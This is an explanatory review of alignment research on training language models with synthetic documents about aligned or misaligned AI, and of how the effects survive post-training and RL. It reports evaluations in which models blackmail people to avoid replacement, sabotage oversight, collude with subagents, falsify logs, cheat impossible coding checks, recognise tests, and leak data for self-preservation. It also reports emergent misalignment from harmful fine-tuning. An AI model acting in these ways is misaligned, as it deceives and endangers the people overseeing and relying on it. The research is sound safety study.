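| Alignment | Midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Alignment | Continued pretraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Misalignment | Throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misalignment | Midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
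| Misalignment | Continued pretraining | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

The later the documents came in training, the larger their effect on the base models (the models before post-training). After 550 billion tokens of ordinary training, another billion were enough to move the rate on Article questions from about 45% to either 1% or 74%. Later data could therefore still change this disposition, at least as the test measures it. The relative dose was about 0.2%, roughly a fortieth of that in the main Pythia experiment. However, half the text in the altered segment directly described how AI systems behave, whereas the Pythia edit changed only pronouns.

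### Which comparisons are branches

Each model that received documents throughout training came from its own pretraining run, with the data in a different order, rather than branching from another run. Tice and colleagues took the pretrained checkpoint for the unfiltered model from an earlier project. The measured effects of adding documents from the start could therefore include some variation between runs.

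Both midtraining interventions branch from the checkpoint at the end of the unfiltered model's pretraining. The unfiltered model, which is the control, continued from the same checkpoint with ordinary midtraining. It was trained on about 1% fewer tokens in this stage because Tice and colleagues added the synthetic documents to the usual data without removing anything, but this difference is unlikely to matter much.

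The continued-pretraining models are also branches, taken from the end of the unfiltered model's midtraining, but they lack a proper neutral control. The unfiltered model stopped training at that point, while its branches trained on another billion tokens with the learning rate raised from zero to its midtraining peak. The earlier work on re-warming showed that raising the learning rate can affect a model whatever the data contains. A suitable control would have trained on a billion tokens of replayed text under the same schedule.

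The branches with alignment and misalignment documents can serve as controls for each other, since they had the same amount of training, learning rate and kinds of document. They differ mainly in what the AI in the documents decided to do. On Article questions, the gap between them was 61 points after midtraining and 73 points after continued pretraining. Re-warming can't explain why one branch moved almost to zero and the other well above 50%, so the content of the documents must account for most of the gap.

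It is less clear whether the stage of training explains why later documents had a larger effect. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the midtraining data but half of the continued-pretraining data. Midtraining scattered them among 50 billion tokens of other text, while continued pretraining fit them into about 240 steps just before the test. The learning rate reached the same peak in both stages but fell to zero much faster in continued pretraining. Any of these differences could have contributed. Isolating the effect of the stage would take an experiment like the one suggested for the pronoun swaps, with an equal amount of ordinary training before each test.

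Comparing the models with documents throughout to those with documents only in midtraining helps a little, because both trained on synthetic documents at the same rate during midtraining. The main difference is the 5 billion tokens of documents in pretraining, which seem to have weakened the effect. The misaligned rate was 51% with misalignment documents throughout and 67% with them only in midtraining. For alignment documents, the rates were 9% and 6%. Perhaps the models that had already trained on billions of tokens of such documents predicted the new ones fairly well, so the new ones changed the weights less.

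Tice and colleagues tested the models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. The model with misalignment documents throughout became substantially less misaligned over the first 2,000 steps, although the share of those documents in its data had not changed. The researchers found no obvious error in their setup that would explain this. The model may simply have changed how it handled multiple-choice questions, which they deliberately introduced in midtraining. Most of the models were close to their final rates early in midtraining, which suggests that fewer documents might have had much the same effect.

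### What remained after post-training

Tice and colleagues then post-trained every model using the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, starting with more than two million example conversations. On Article questions, the model trained with alignment documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in continued pretraining and 34.9% for the unfiltered model. The effect of the alignment documents therefore persisted through post-training in both cases.

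The 2-point difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is about as large as the error bars, which reflect variation between prompt formats. It also reverses in a parallel set of models for which Tice and colleagues added alignment documents to filtered data, where the rate was 11.9% with continued pretraining and 15.6% with documents added throughout. The results are therefore poor evidence that 5.5 billion tokens of documents from the start work better than 500 million at the end.

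The model with alignment documents only in midtraining did worse than both, at 24.2%. Tice and colleagues write that midtraining interventions capture the majority of the benefit, which is true of the base models. After post-training, with the prompts in the table, midtraining achieved about half of the reduction that came from adding documents throughout. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant," it achieved about three quarters. Continued pretraining achieved over 90% in both cases.

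One way to measure persistence is to take the gap between two models after post-training as a share of the gap before it. The result depends heavily on which model serves as the control, as the Article questions show:

| Stage of alignment documents | Gap to unfiltered model, before → after | Share remaining | Gap to matching misalignment model, before → after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
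| Throughout | 35.5 → 21.7 points | 61% | 41.6 → 13.7 points | 33% |
| Midtraining | 38.7 → 10.7 points | 28% | 61.2 → 20.4 points | 33% |
| Continued pretraining | 43.8 → 19.7 points | 45% | 72.6 → 30.5 points | 42% |

The effect of adding documents throughout training persisted best when the unfiltered model was the control, but adding them during continued pretraining had the most persistent effect when the misalignment models were the controls. Persistence did not fall steadily in either case as the documents came later. Experiments that vary the timing more carefully are needed to test whether the effects of data introduced earlier persist better through later training.

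Some of the apparent effect of post-training may also come from changing the prompt. Tice and colleagues told the base models that they were an AI, but the post-training figures above come from prompts without such a statement. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the post-trained unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41.0% of the time, not much less than the 44.7% for its base model. With that prompt, the gap between the unfiltered model and the model trained with alignment documents throughout was 81% as large as before post-training.

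A general loss of ability doesn't explain the benefit of alignment documents, because it would push scores towards 50%. The documents did lower the average score across seven capability benchmarks, from 49% for the unfiltered model to 45% for the model with alignment documents throughout training and 47% for each of the two later interventions. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% with the documents throughout.

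### Two results that don't fit the hypothesis

After post-training, the model with misalignment documents added throughout training was less misaligned than the unfiltered model. It chose the misaligned action on 26.9% of Article questions, compared with the unfiltered model's 34.9%. It also did better on Textbook questions and under every system prompt Tice and colleagues tried. This result would not be expected if descriptions of misaligned AI simply made models more misaligned.

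On Textbook questions, the result strongly resembles a latent effect. The two models had nearly the same rates before post-training, 40.1% and 39.6%, but after identical post-training the rates were 19.0% and 29.2%. The misalignment documents may have taught the model to recognise misaligned behaviour, which could have made it easier to train away. Tice and colleagues cite research in which some toxic text in pretraining ultimately led to safer models, but they don't claim to have explained their own result. The models that saw misalignment documents only in midtraining or afterwards remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model, so the latent effect, if real, may depend on long exposure.

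However, the two models come from separate pretraining runs, with only one model from each. A difference of 8 to 10 points might reflect chance variation in how the two runs responded to post-training. The comparison between branches is more reliable, and it supports the original hypothesis. When Tice and colleagues added misalignment documents to midtraining, the model was more misaligned than its control both before and after post-training.

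The other surprise is that post-training made the models with alignment documents worse. The rate for the model with documents throughout rose slightly, from 9.2% to 13.2%, which was still the lowest rate after post-training among the models trained on unfiltered data. It rose more for the models that saw the documents later, from 6.0% to 24.2% for midtraining and from 0.9% to 15.2% for continued pretraining. All three stayed well below the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues note that the safety examples in their post-training data did not target the risks in the test questions. Post-training may therefore have moved every model towards a more average way of answering, which improved the misaligned models and made the most aligned ones worse.

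### Further fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data

Companies that adopt a finished model often fine-tune it for a practical task. To test whether this undoes the effect of the documents, Tice and colleagues trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The assistants generally kept the rates they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data.

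The researchers had reported a more dramatic result in an earlier draft. Their forum post about it, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, describes a similar test with about 120 million tokens, after which the unfiltered and misalignment models returned to the rates of their base models. This seemed to show that post-training had only suppressed the original disposition. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the test with much more data and a slightly different mix. They added a footnote to the post saying they were now convinced they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

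The new result is good evidence that the effect persists through this kind of training. But the data had little to do with how an AI should behave, and the models had already seen its multiple-choice questions in midtraining. As with the compassion for animals described earlier, the effect might weaken under training that pushes the model to behave differently.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether the documents protect against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misaligned in many unrelated situations. They fine-tuned assistants built from the four from-scratch models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take part in extreme sports. They then asked the assistants open-ended questions on other subjects, and GPT-4o rated the answers for alignment and coherence.

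All four models developed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on each of the three datasets, and none did consistently better. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the model trained with alignment documents throughout recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Misaligned choices on the two-option questions also increased substantially. So a model can begin with a much better alignment prior and still have no clear advantage when later fine-tuning pushes it towards misalignment. The documents were about AI systems in high-stakes situations, whereas the fine-tuning examples showed an assistant giving ordinary users bad advice. Documents about such conversations might have offered more protection, but the experiments didn't test this.

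### Single runs, similar documents and simple post-training

The lack of repeated runs is a serious limitation. Tice and colleagues say they could not afford several random seeds, since a full training run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds, and they tested their models with several prompts and at several points in midtraining. Those tests help with measurement noise but don't show how another run would have turned out. The large benefit of alignment documents would probably appear again in repeated runs, since it appears at all three stages and on both filtered and unfiltered data, but the ranking of the stages after post-training might change. Going by the token counts, repeating continued pretraining and post-training would cost only about 1% as much as a full run, so checking that part of the experiment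 should be affordable.

Another objection is that the documents closely resemble the test. The models that wrote them worked directly from the Article questions, so the training data covered each tested scenario thousands of times, along with what the AI decided to do. The alignment documents worked about as well on the Textbook questions, which partly answers the objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same style, and they cover many of the same themes, such as deception and power-seeking. The Textbook results therefore show that the effect extends to new scenarios of the same kind, but not that it extends to other kinds of behaviour.

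Tice and colleagues suggest that this similarity may be the main reason their documents worked so well. They also added fiction to midtraining, including classic novels such as Huckleberry Finn rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI character. The stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did, perhaps because they were less similar to the test, or because most of a novel is plot and setting. On a personality questionnaire, the alignment documents lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected broader traits such as extraversion. Post-training removed most of these differences. These results suggest that the documents had a fairly narrow effect.

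Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting. A model may have learned that AI systems in such stories report the security flaw, and answer accordingly, without being any more likely to report one while working on real code. In the forum post, the researchers describe their rates as "self-report rather than propensities in realistic environments". They say that models of this size can't handle realistic tasks with tools and long contexts, and that they preferred to use their computing budget to compare many small models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines the question with a larger reasoning model.

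Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their post-training was also simple. It included no reinforcement learning and no training on a set of written principles, both of which are common at leading AI companies. They also tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which reached 15.2% on Article questions, the same rate as their model with alignment documents in continued pretraining. Olmo 3 was trained on roughly ten times as much text and with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Still, it shows that a model of about this size can do just as well on the test without these documents, and the documents might add much less to a model like that.

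In the forum discussion of the draft, one reader asked for another baseline, in which the ordinary pretrained model is fine-tuned on the same number and kind of alignment documents before post-training. The reader guessed that what the documents contained mattered more than when the model saw them, and gave even odds that the effect would persist just as well this way. The researchers replied that they planned to compare different stages, and that there may be practical reasons to add alignment documents sooner because late training is valuable for improving capabilities.

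The continued-pretraining model scores 15.2% after post-training, which is close to this baseline and broadly in line with the reader's guess. The comparison is imperfect because this model saw 500 million tokens of documents, while the model that had them throughout saw 5.5 billion. Since the smaller amount did nearly as well, any advantage from early exposure must be small or appear only in tests the researchers did not run.

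## OpenAI's test of the same documents on a reasoning model

The documents in the 6.9B study had a large effect, but the study used small models trained without reinforcement learning and tested them only on choosing between two written options. In March 2026, OpenAI published an experiment in which its researchers trained a larger model on the same documents, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They tested it on the original questions, in conversations, and on tasks in which it could take actions.

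### Three branches from one pretrained model

OpenAI's researchers started from a pretrained model about as large as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and made three branches. They trained one on 230,000 alignment documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of misalignment documents. The third, the baseline, skipped this step.

The two document branches were trained only on the documents at this stage, whereas Tice and colleagues had always mixed the documents with ordinary training data. Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the 6.9B study, has written in online comments that safety researchers often leave out such replayed data and then struggle with incoherent models that have forgotten earlier training. Leaving it out doesn't seem to have done much harm here, since after post-training all three branches scored about equally well on GPQA Diamond, a set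 of difficult science questions, and on competitive programming problems.

The documents probably added very little text relative to the pretraining corpus. OpenAI does not give the size of that corpus, but if it matched Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, the documents added about 0.006%. In the continued-pretraining experiment with the 6.9B model, the documents added about 0.09%, excluding the replayed text, which is roughly 16 times the percentage in OpenAI's test.

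All three branches then had the same SFT and the same RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The RL used verifiable rewards, which depend on whether an answer is correct. The researchers did no safety training.

The experiment left out safety training, which could have hidden a real effect of the documents by pushing all three branches towards the same good behaviour, or could have worked better on one branch than on another. Leaving it out makes a difference between the branches easier to trace to the documents. It also makes the experiment less realistic, since companies normally give a model safety training before they release it. The experiment can't show whether the documents add anything on top of that training, which is what a developer wants to know. It also can't detect a latent effect that only safety training would bring out.

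### The original two-choice questions

On both the Article and Textbook questions, the alignment branch chose the aligned action most often, followed by the baseline and then the misalignment branch, as the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. The gaps were smaller on the Textbook questions, which had no matching documents. The effect of the documents persisted through reasoning training, at least on questions that closely resemble the documents.

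All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the 6.9B models had, and they differed less from one another. OpenAI compares its results with alignment rates of about 60% and 75% in the earlier study. These are close to the rates for the models that saw documents only in midtraining. After post-training, those models chose the aligned action on 55% of Article questions if they had seen misalignment documents and 76% if they had seen alignment documents.

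A model that already makes the aligned choice nearly every time has little room to improve, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a weaker effect. Going from 55% to 76% multiplies the odds of an aligned choice by roughly 2.5. The same factor would take a model from 90% to only about 96%.

During RL, the scores of the alignment branch and the baseline stayed level or got slightly worse. The misalignment branch improved for a while and then got worse again, but RL did not close the gap between the branches. Each branch was run only once, so it's hard to know whether the reversal is more than noise.

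### Conversations

The researchers then ran seven chat evaluations, most of which resembled the documents much less. The last column of the table shows which document branch behaved better.

| Evaluation | What the model faces | Better branch |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec compliance | Prompts aimed at individual rules in the company's published guidelines for its models | About equal |
| Production deception | Real ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, that tend to draw deceptive replies | About equal |
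| Alignment generalization benchmark | Difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, such as health and law, with marks for concern about long-term outcomes and human agency | Misalignment |
| Emergent misalignment | Prompts that may draw harmful advice, false claims, insecure code or power-seeking statements | About equal |
| Blackmail | A scenario in which the model faces replacement and could blackmail a person | Alignment |
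| Oversight sabotage | A chance to remove safety checks that get in the way of the model's assigned goal | About equal |
| Alignment questions | 150 questions about the model's goals, behaviour and preferences | About equal |

Both document branches did at least as well as the baseline on all seven conversational evaluations, and substantially better on the blackmail scenario and the alignment generalization benchmark. This does not fit well with the hypothesis, supported by the two-choice questions, that descriptions of badly behaved AI systems make a model behave badly. If that were true, the misalignment branch should have done worse than the baseline, which never saw such descriptions.

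The two exceptions in the table may partly reflect how closely each evaluation resembles the documents. AI safety writing often features an AI that faces replacement and can prevent it, and many of the two-choice questions concern self-preservation. The alignment generalization benchmark is mostly about human affairs, so a story about an AI's decision regarding its successor is less obviously relevant. That could explain why the alignment documents had no advantage on this benchmark, but not why the misalignment documents did better.

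Scores rose during RL on every chat evaluation except blackmail, even though the RL tasks did not target safety. OpenAI found that additional RL affected scores more than the choice of documents did, except on the two-choice questions.

### Tasks in which the model acts

The remaining tests were agentic, meaning that the model carries out a task by taking actions. Some came from a suite associated with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, and measured how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. The others gave the model impossible coding problems, such as writing a program that runs faster than any correct solution could, so a model that passed the automatic checks must have cheated.

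Averaged over these tests, the three branches did not differ significantly. The alignment branch did best on Subagent Collusion and Log Falsification and worst on Long Document Verification. One of the alignment documents follows an AI monitor that reviews another AI's code and stays honest about it, which sounds fairly similar to a collusion test. The documents may have helped where an agentic task resembled them. But with several tests and a single run per branch, each branch would probably come first on something by chance.

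After RL, the documents still had a clear effect on the two-choice questions, which are closest to the documents, so the results don't quite match OpenAI's summary that effects this close "tend to disappear" after reasoning training. The effect was missing on average from the agentic tests, but a model fresh from pretraining can't carry out such tasks reliably, so there is no earlier measurement to compare with. This would be a failure of persistence only if the documents had produced a tendency to act well or badly and post-training then removed it. The documents may never have produced one.

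They might never have produced one, plausibly because a coding task has little in common with a magazine feature about an honest AI. A model can answer a two-choice question by recalling the stories, but in the middle of a coding task it has code and error messages in front of it, and RL has rewarded it thousands of times for getting programs to pass their checks.

A later experiment found a similar split between what models say and what they choose. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about an invented world in which AI dispatchers follow a charter when they assign crews to trading voyages. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. In later tests where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter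 90% of the time. The researchers also trained a second version, changing 164 of the examples so that the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew against the charter. This version followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in ordinary chat the two versions discussed and endorsed it about equally often.

Baines and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with RL, using a 26-billion-parameter model. Training on the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when they fine-tuned the model on examples. When they instead used RL on the same kind of task, without letting the model reason first, the difference from the control was 8%, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. A version that could reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

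The control in the RL comparison trained on only 50 million tokens of unrelated text, while the charter model trained on 190 million tokens, so the two were not properly matched. But the extra training can hardly explain why the charter model's lead was so small. The result makes it more likely that RL weakens the influence of documents on a model's choices, even when the model can still recall their contents.

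### The salience explanation

OpenAI's researchers write that they have no good explanation for why misalignment documents sometimes led to better behaviour than alignment documents. They tentatively suggest that both kinds of document make alignment failures more salient to the model. A model that has seen thousands of stories in which an AI deceives its overseer, or refuses to, may form a clearer concept of such deception. Later training could then use that concept and need fewer examples to improve behaviour. If so, whether the AI in each story chose to deceive would matter less than the story being about that choice.

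This would also help explain the odd result in the 6.9B study, where the model trained on misalignment documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model. One of the researchers who made the documents drew a similar conclusion from the new chat results, that most of the effect came from salience rather than from giving the model a well-behaved persona to imitate. This is a considerable change from the original hypothesis, which attributed the effect to the persona.

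The explanation is incomplete, because a clearer concept of deception helps later training only if that training rewards the model for avoiding deception. This training rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code and reasoning. The rise in chat scores during RL suggests that something in it still improved behaviour. Perhaps the models became better at working out what a situation required, but it is unclear why they would need stories about AI systems for that.

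If salience makes RL more efficient, the document branches should improve faster than the baseline, and the gap should grow during RL. A gap that already exists when RL begins must have come from the documents themselves or from SFT. According to the same researcher, the documents helped chat scores most in the early steps of RL. That looks more like a gap that existed before RL than one that grew during it, although very rapid learning at the start of RL could produce the same pattern.

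A more basic problem is that no branch trained on 340 million tokens of neutral text. Comparing the two document branches shows that what the AI in the documents decided made little difference in most conversations. But the case for salience depends on comparing both branches with the baseline, and they differ from it in the subject of the documents, the amount of training, and the large quantity of prose by other language models that they trained on.

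The last difference could matter because the models that wrote the documents had been trained as assistants, so even a story about a deceptive AI may reflect some of an assistant's judgements. OpenAI reproduces part of a misalignment document written as a news feature, in which an AI monitor keeps quiet about a security flaw. The article includes a promise to explain what this implies for future safety design. A model could learn from it that AI systems keep quiet about such flaws, but also that people regard this as a failure.

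Two more branches would do much to separate these possibilities. One would train on 340 million tokens of ordinary text, and the other on the same amount of model-written documents about a subject unrelated to AI. If either did as well in conversations as the existing document branches, salience would no longer be needed to explain the improvement. The case for salience would be much stronger if both performed like the baseline. Repeating the baseline run would also help, because a single unlucky run could have lowered its scores on all seven chat evaluations.

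The researchers also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests. A model trained on many stories about AI systems in contrived dilemmas may notice when it is in one and behave well for that reason. The two chat evaluations with substantial gaps both used invented situations, while the one drawn from real conversations had no substantial gap, which is the pattern test recognition would produce. But the oversight sabotage scenarios were also invented, and they showed no substantial gap. Comparing how often each branch mentions being tested in its written reasoning would be a fairly easy check, though a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

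### Other documents, larger doses and earlier training

The researcher who favoured salience was otherwise more hopeful about the results than OpenAI was, noting that the differences on the two-choice questions persisted through a large amount of RL, that the documents had not reduced measured capabilities, and that the alignment branch did better on some of the agentic tests that the documents matched most closely. These points are accurate, but the last depends on selecting individual tests after seeing the results.

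O'Brien still considers self-fulfilling misalignment a real phenomenon. He is unsure whether it is among the more important risks, and thinks researchers need to find out whether it becomes stronger or weaker in larger models. The OpenAI experiment can't show which, because it changed model size, dose and post-training all at once.

OpenAI's researchers call their results preliminary and list several things they did not try, including training on more data, since 340 million tokens may have been too few. But that amount was enough to shift the model's answers to the two-choice questions, so the model had evidently learned something about how AI systems behave in the stories. More stories of the same kind might strengthen what it learned without making it more relevant to a coding task.

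The researchers added the documents in midtraining because it is easier to experiment with than pretraining, but they think adding them earlier might produce tendencies that last better through RL. The 6.9B study offers little support for this, though its post-training did not include RL.

Other kinds of document look more promising. The researchers mention demonstrations of good behaviour, text about the rules a model should follow, and examples of reasoning about how to comply with them. There is already some evidence that text about rules helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents about the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The baseline in that study also skipped the document stage, so the comparison has the same weakness as OpenAI's.

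Members of the two teams have since worked together on another approach. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems behave badly only in a special context, marked by a newly invented token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice with this token in the system prompt and tested it without the token. The misalignment rate, averaged over tests on other subjects, was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents.

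Stories about AI misbehaviour can thus make a model safer if they teach it to confine the misbehaviour to a particular context. This mechanism is more specific than salience because it depends on what the documents say about the context. The method also worked when the later training was RL. But it was no better than telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice, which takes far fewer resources. Prompts similar to those used in the fine-tuning also brought some of the misalignment back, even without the token. The results did not carry over reliably to models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign that the method is sensitive to training details.

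## Training on a model's written principles before fine-tuning

The documents in OpenAI's experiment described what AI systems did in particular situations. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have instead trained models on documents that discuss the principles a developer wants its model to follow and the reasons for them. In most of these experiments, they then fine-tuned the model on conversations in which an assistant acts on those principles. The documents may therefore work by changing what the model learns from the conversations.

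### Several lessons from the same demonstrations

Some developers set out how their model should behave in a document called a constitution or Model Spec. They usually teach this behaviour by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, meaning conversations in which the assistant behaves as the document prescribes. But a model can generalise from any set of demonstrations in several ways. If the assistant always declines to search a user's private files, the model could learn to respect privacy, to leave files alone or to refuse requests that look unusual. These tendencies lead to different behaviour in situations the training data did not cover, and the demonstrations don't show which one the developer intended.

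In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to resolve this ambiguity by training the model on varied synthetic documents that discuss its spec before fine-tuning it on demonstrations. The lead researchers were in Anthropic's fellowship programme and had supervisors at the company, so these are the company's results on its own method. However, the experiments used open models, and Baines and colleagues have since repeated parts of them.

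### One set of cheese preferences, two values

In the clearest experiment, Li and colleagues held the fine-tuning data constant and varied the documents used in the earlier training. They wrote two specs that prescribe the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One spec justifies them by the value of affordable, accessible things, and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences.

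Each model generalised to the value in its own spec. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, so the result does not depend on a single run.

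The two models started from the same checkpoint and had the same fine-tuning data, so the difference in their final values must come from the documents.

Documents that praise American culture could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't yet show that they changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues partly checked this with models trained on the documents and general instruction data, but not on the cheese conversations. These models expressed the intended values less than models trained on both the documents and the conversations.

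A full test needs four models, with and without each kind of data. Baines and colleagues give a formula for it, which can be rearranged as

interaction = [T(documents, cheese) − T(documents, no cheese)] − [T(no documents, cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)]

where T is how often the model expresses the value. This is nearly the same calculation as the one for a latent effect, except that it compares fine-tuning with and without the cheese data instead of scores before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a model expresses a value 40% of the time with neither kind of data, 55% with the documents alone and 45% with the cheese data alone. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both will score 60%. Models with and without the documents would still differ by 15 points after identical fine-tuning, but the documents would have changed nothing about what the cheese data taught. Only a score above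 60% would indicate that.

Baines and colleagues ran this test on six models, approximating the original method because not all of its data and scoring code was public. The table gives the interaction in percentage points.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
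| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Six of the twelve interactions are clearly positive, one is marginal and five are indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues describe the effects as small and inconsistent, which seems fair, given that only Granite shows a clear interaction for both values. Still, so many positive results and no clearly negative one would be surprising if the documents never affected what the models learned from the cheese data. The error bars don't include variation between training runs, because each condition had only one run.

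An interaction can be positive even when fine-tuning lowers the score. OLMo trained on the America documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese data than with it. The interaction is positive only because the cheese data lowered the score even more in the model that had not seen the documents. So the documents changed the effect of the fine-tuning, but the cheese conversations did not teach the model to be pro-American.

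The inoculation experiment is further evidence that earlier documents can change the effect of later data. O'Brien and colleagues included a control model that had the same harmful fine-tuning and the same system prompts, but none of the documents about the special context. The prompts alone did not reduce its misalignment. Their reference to a special context made a difference only when earlier documents had explained what it meant.

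### From simple conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tested the method on what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the emails that it may be replaced. It can then try to prevent this, for example by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

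The spec for this experiment gives guidance on self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations, so they looked very different from the test, which had tools and a long series of emails.

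In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explains that they trained instruction-tuned models on these documents because they wanted to know whether the method could improve production models. The cheese experiment used a different order of training, starting with a base model.

The comparison below uses demonstrations that include written reasoning about the spec, an approach modelled on the supervised stage of OpenAI's "deliberative alignment". The remeasured rates come from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

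| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, remeasured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, remeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations only | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

The original and new rates agree closely, and Baines and colleagues also got similar results when they trained some of the models themselves. For Qwen2.5, the documents made a very large difference. For Qwen3, the demonstrations accounted for most of the reduction, and the documents lowered the rate by a further 7 points in the original measurements and only 3 in the new ones.

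Li and colleagues found that training on both the documents and the demonstrations worked much better than training on either alone. On both models, training on the documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also worked better than training on demonstrations with reasoning but no documents.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar misalignment rate if it had first trained on the documents. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. But with enough reasoning demonstrations, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment whether or not it had trained on the documents. They suggest the method may therefore add less when later training is extensive, although a harder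 test might still reveal a difference.

The models trained on documents also remained sensitive to contrary demonstrations. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the responses with ones that violated the spec. Replacing 2% of them (about 200) raised Qwen2.5's misalignment rate from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. Replacing 20% raised the rate with the documents to 67%, where it had been before any of this training. Qwen3 was more resistant, returning to its original rate only when 80% of the responses violated the spec.

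At every level tested, models trained on both the documents and the demonstrations were less misaligned than models trained on the demonstrations alone. But at 2%, misalignment rose about as much with the documents as without them. This doesn't settle whether the documents protected against the contrary examples, because the model trained without the documents was already close to its original rate of misalignment and had little room to get worse. In the original version of this test, Li and colleagues found that misalignment rose less steeply, but their curve for Qwen2.5 began at around 50%, far above the 5% they reported elsewhere for the same training.

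### What the documents need to contain

To test whether explaining rules helps, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second added the values and reasons behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many more specific ones. The two longer specs were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

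Adding either extra rules or explanations to the plain rules reduced misalignment on the email-agent tests. The explanations did more than the extra rules to reduce one failure, in which the model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this failure appeared in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

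These results support explaining the rules, but they don't show that explanations are generally better than detailed rules. The three conditions may also have differed in their demonstrations, since Li and colleagues ran both stages of training separately for each spec and say only that the data was equal in tokens. If the demonstrations also reflected the explanations, the documents may not be the only cause of the results. Fine-tuning all three models on identical demonstrations, as in the cheese experiment, would settle this.

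Baines and colleagues tested whether documents can teach rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrates. Their charter for assigning crews to ships, described earlier, has seven clauses that can decide a choice. The documents covered all seven, but the fine-tuning demonstrations used only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of an AI applying those two clauses with the same amount of general description.

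In another experiment, the researchers used documents to teach models all the unusual rules of an invented programming language, then demonstrated only half of those rules in fine-tuning. The models became more likely to use the demonstrated rules, as expected, but less likely to use the others. The fine-tuning had apparently taught them that the other rules didn't matter in practice. This is a serious problem for the hope that documents can cover situations the demonstrations leave out. However, the rules of a programming language are fairly arbitrary, so a model can't easily infer one from another, as it might with principles that share a justification.

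### Anthropic's work on Claude

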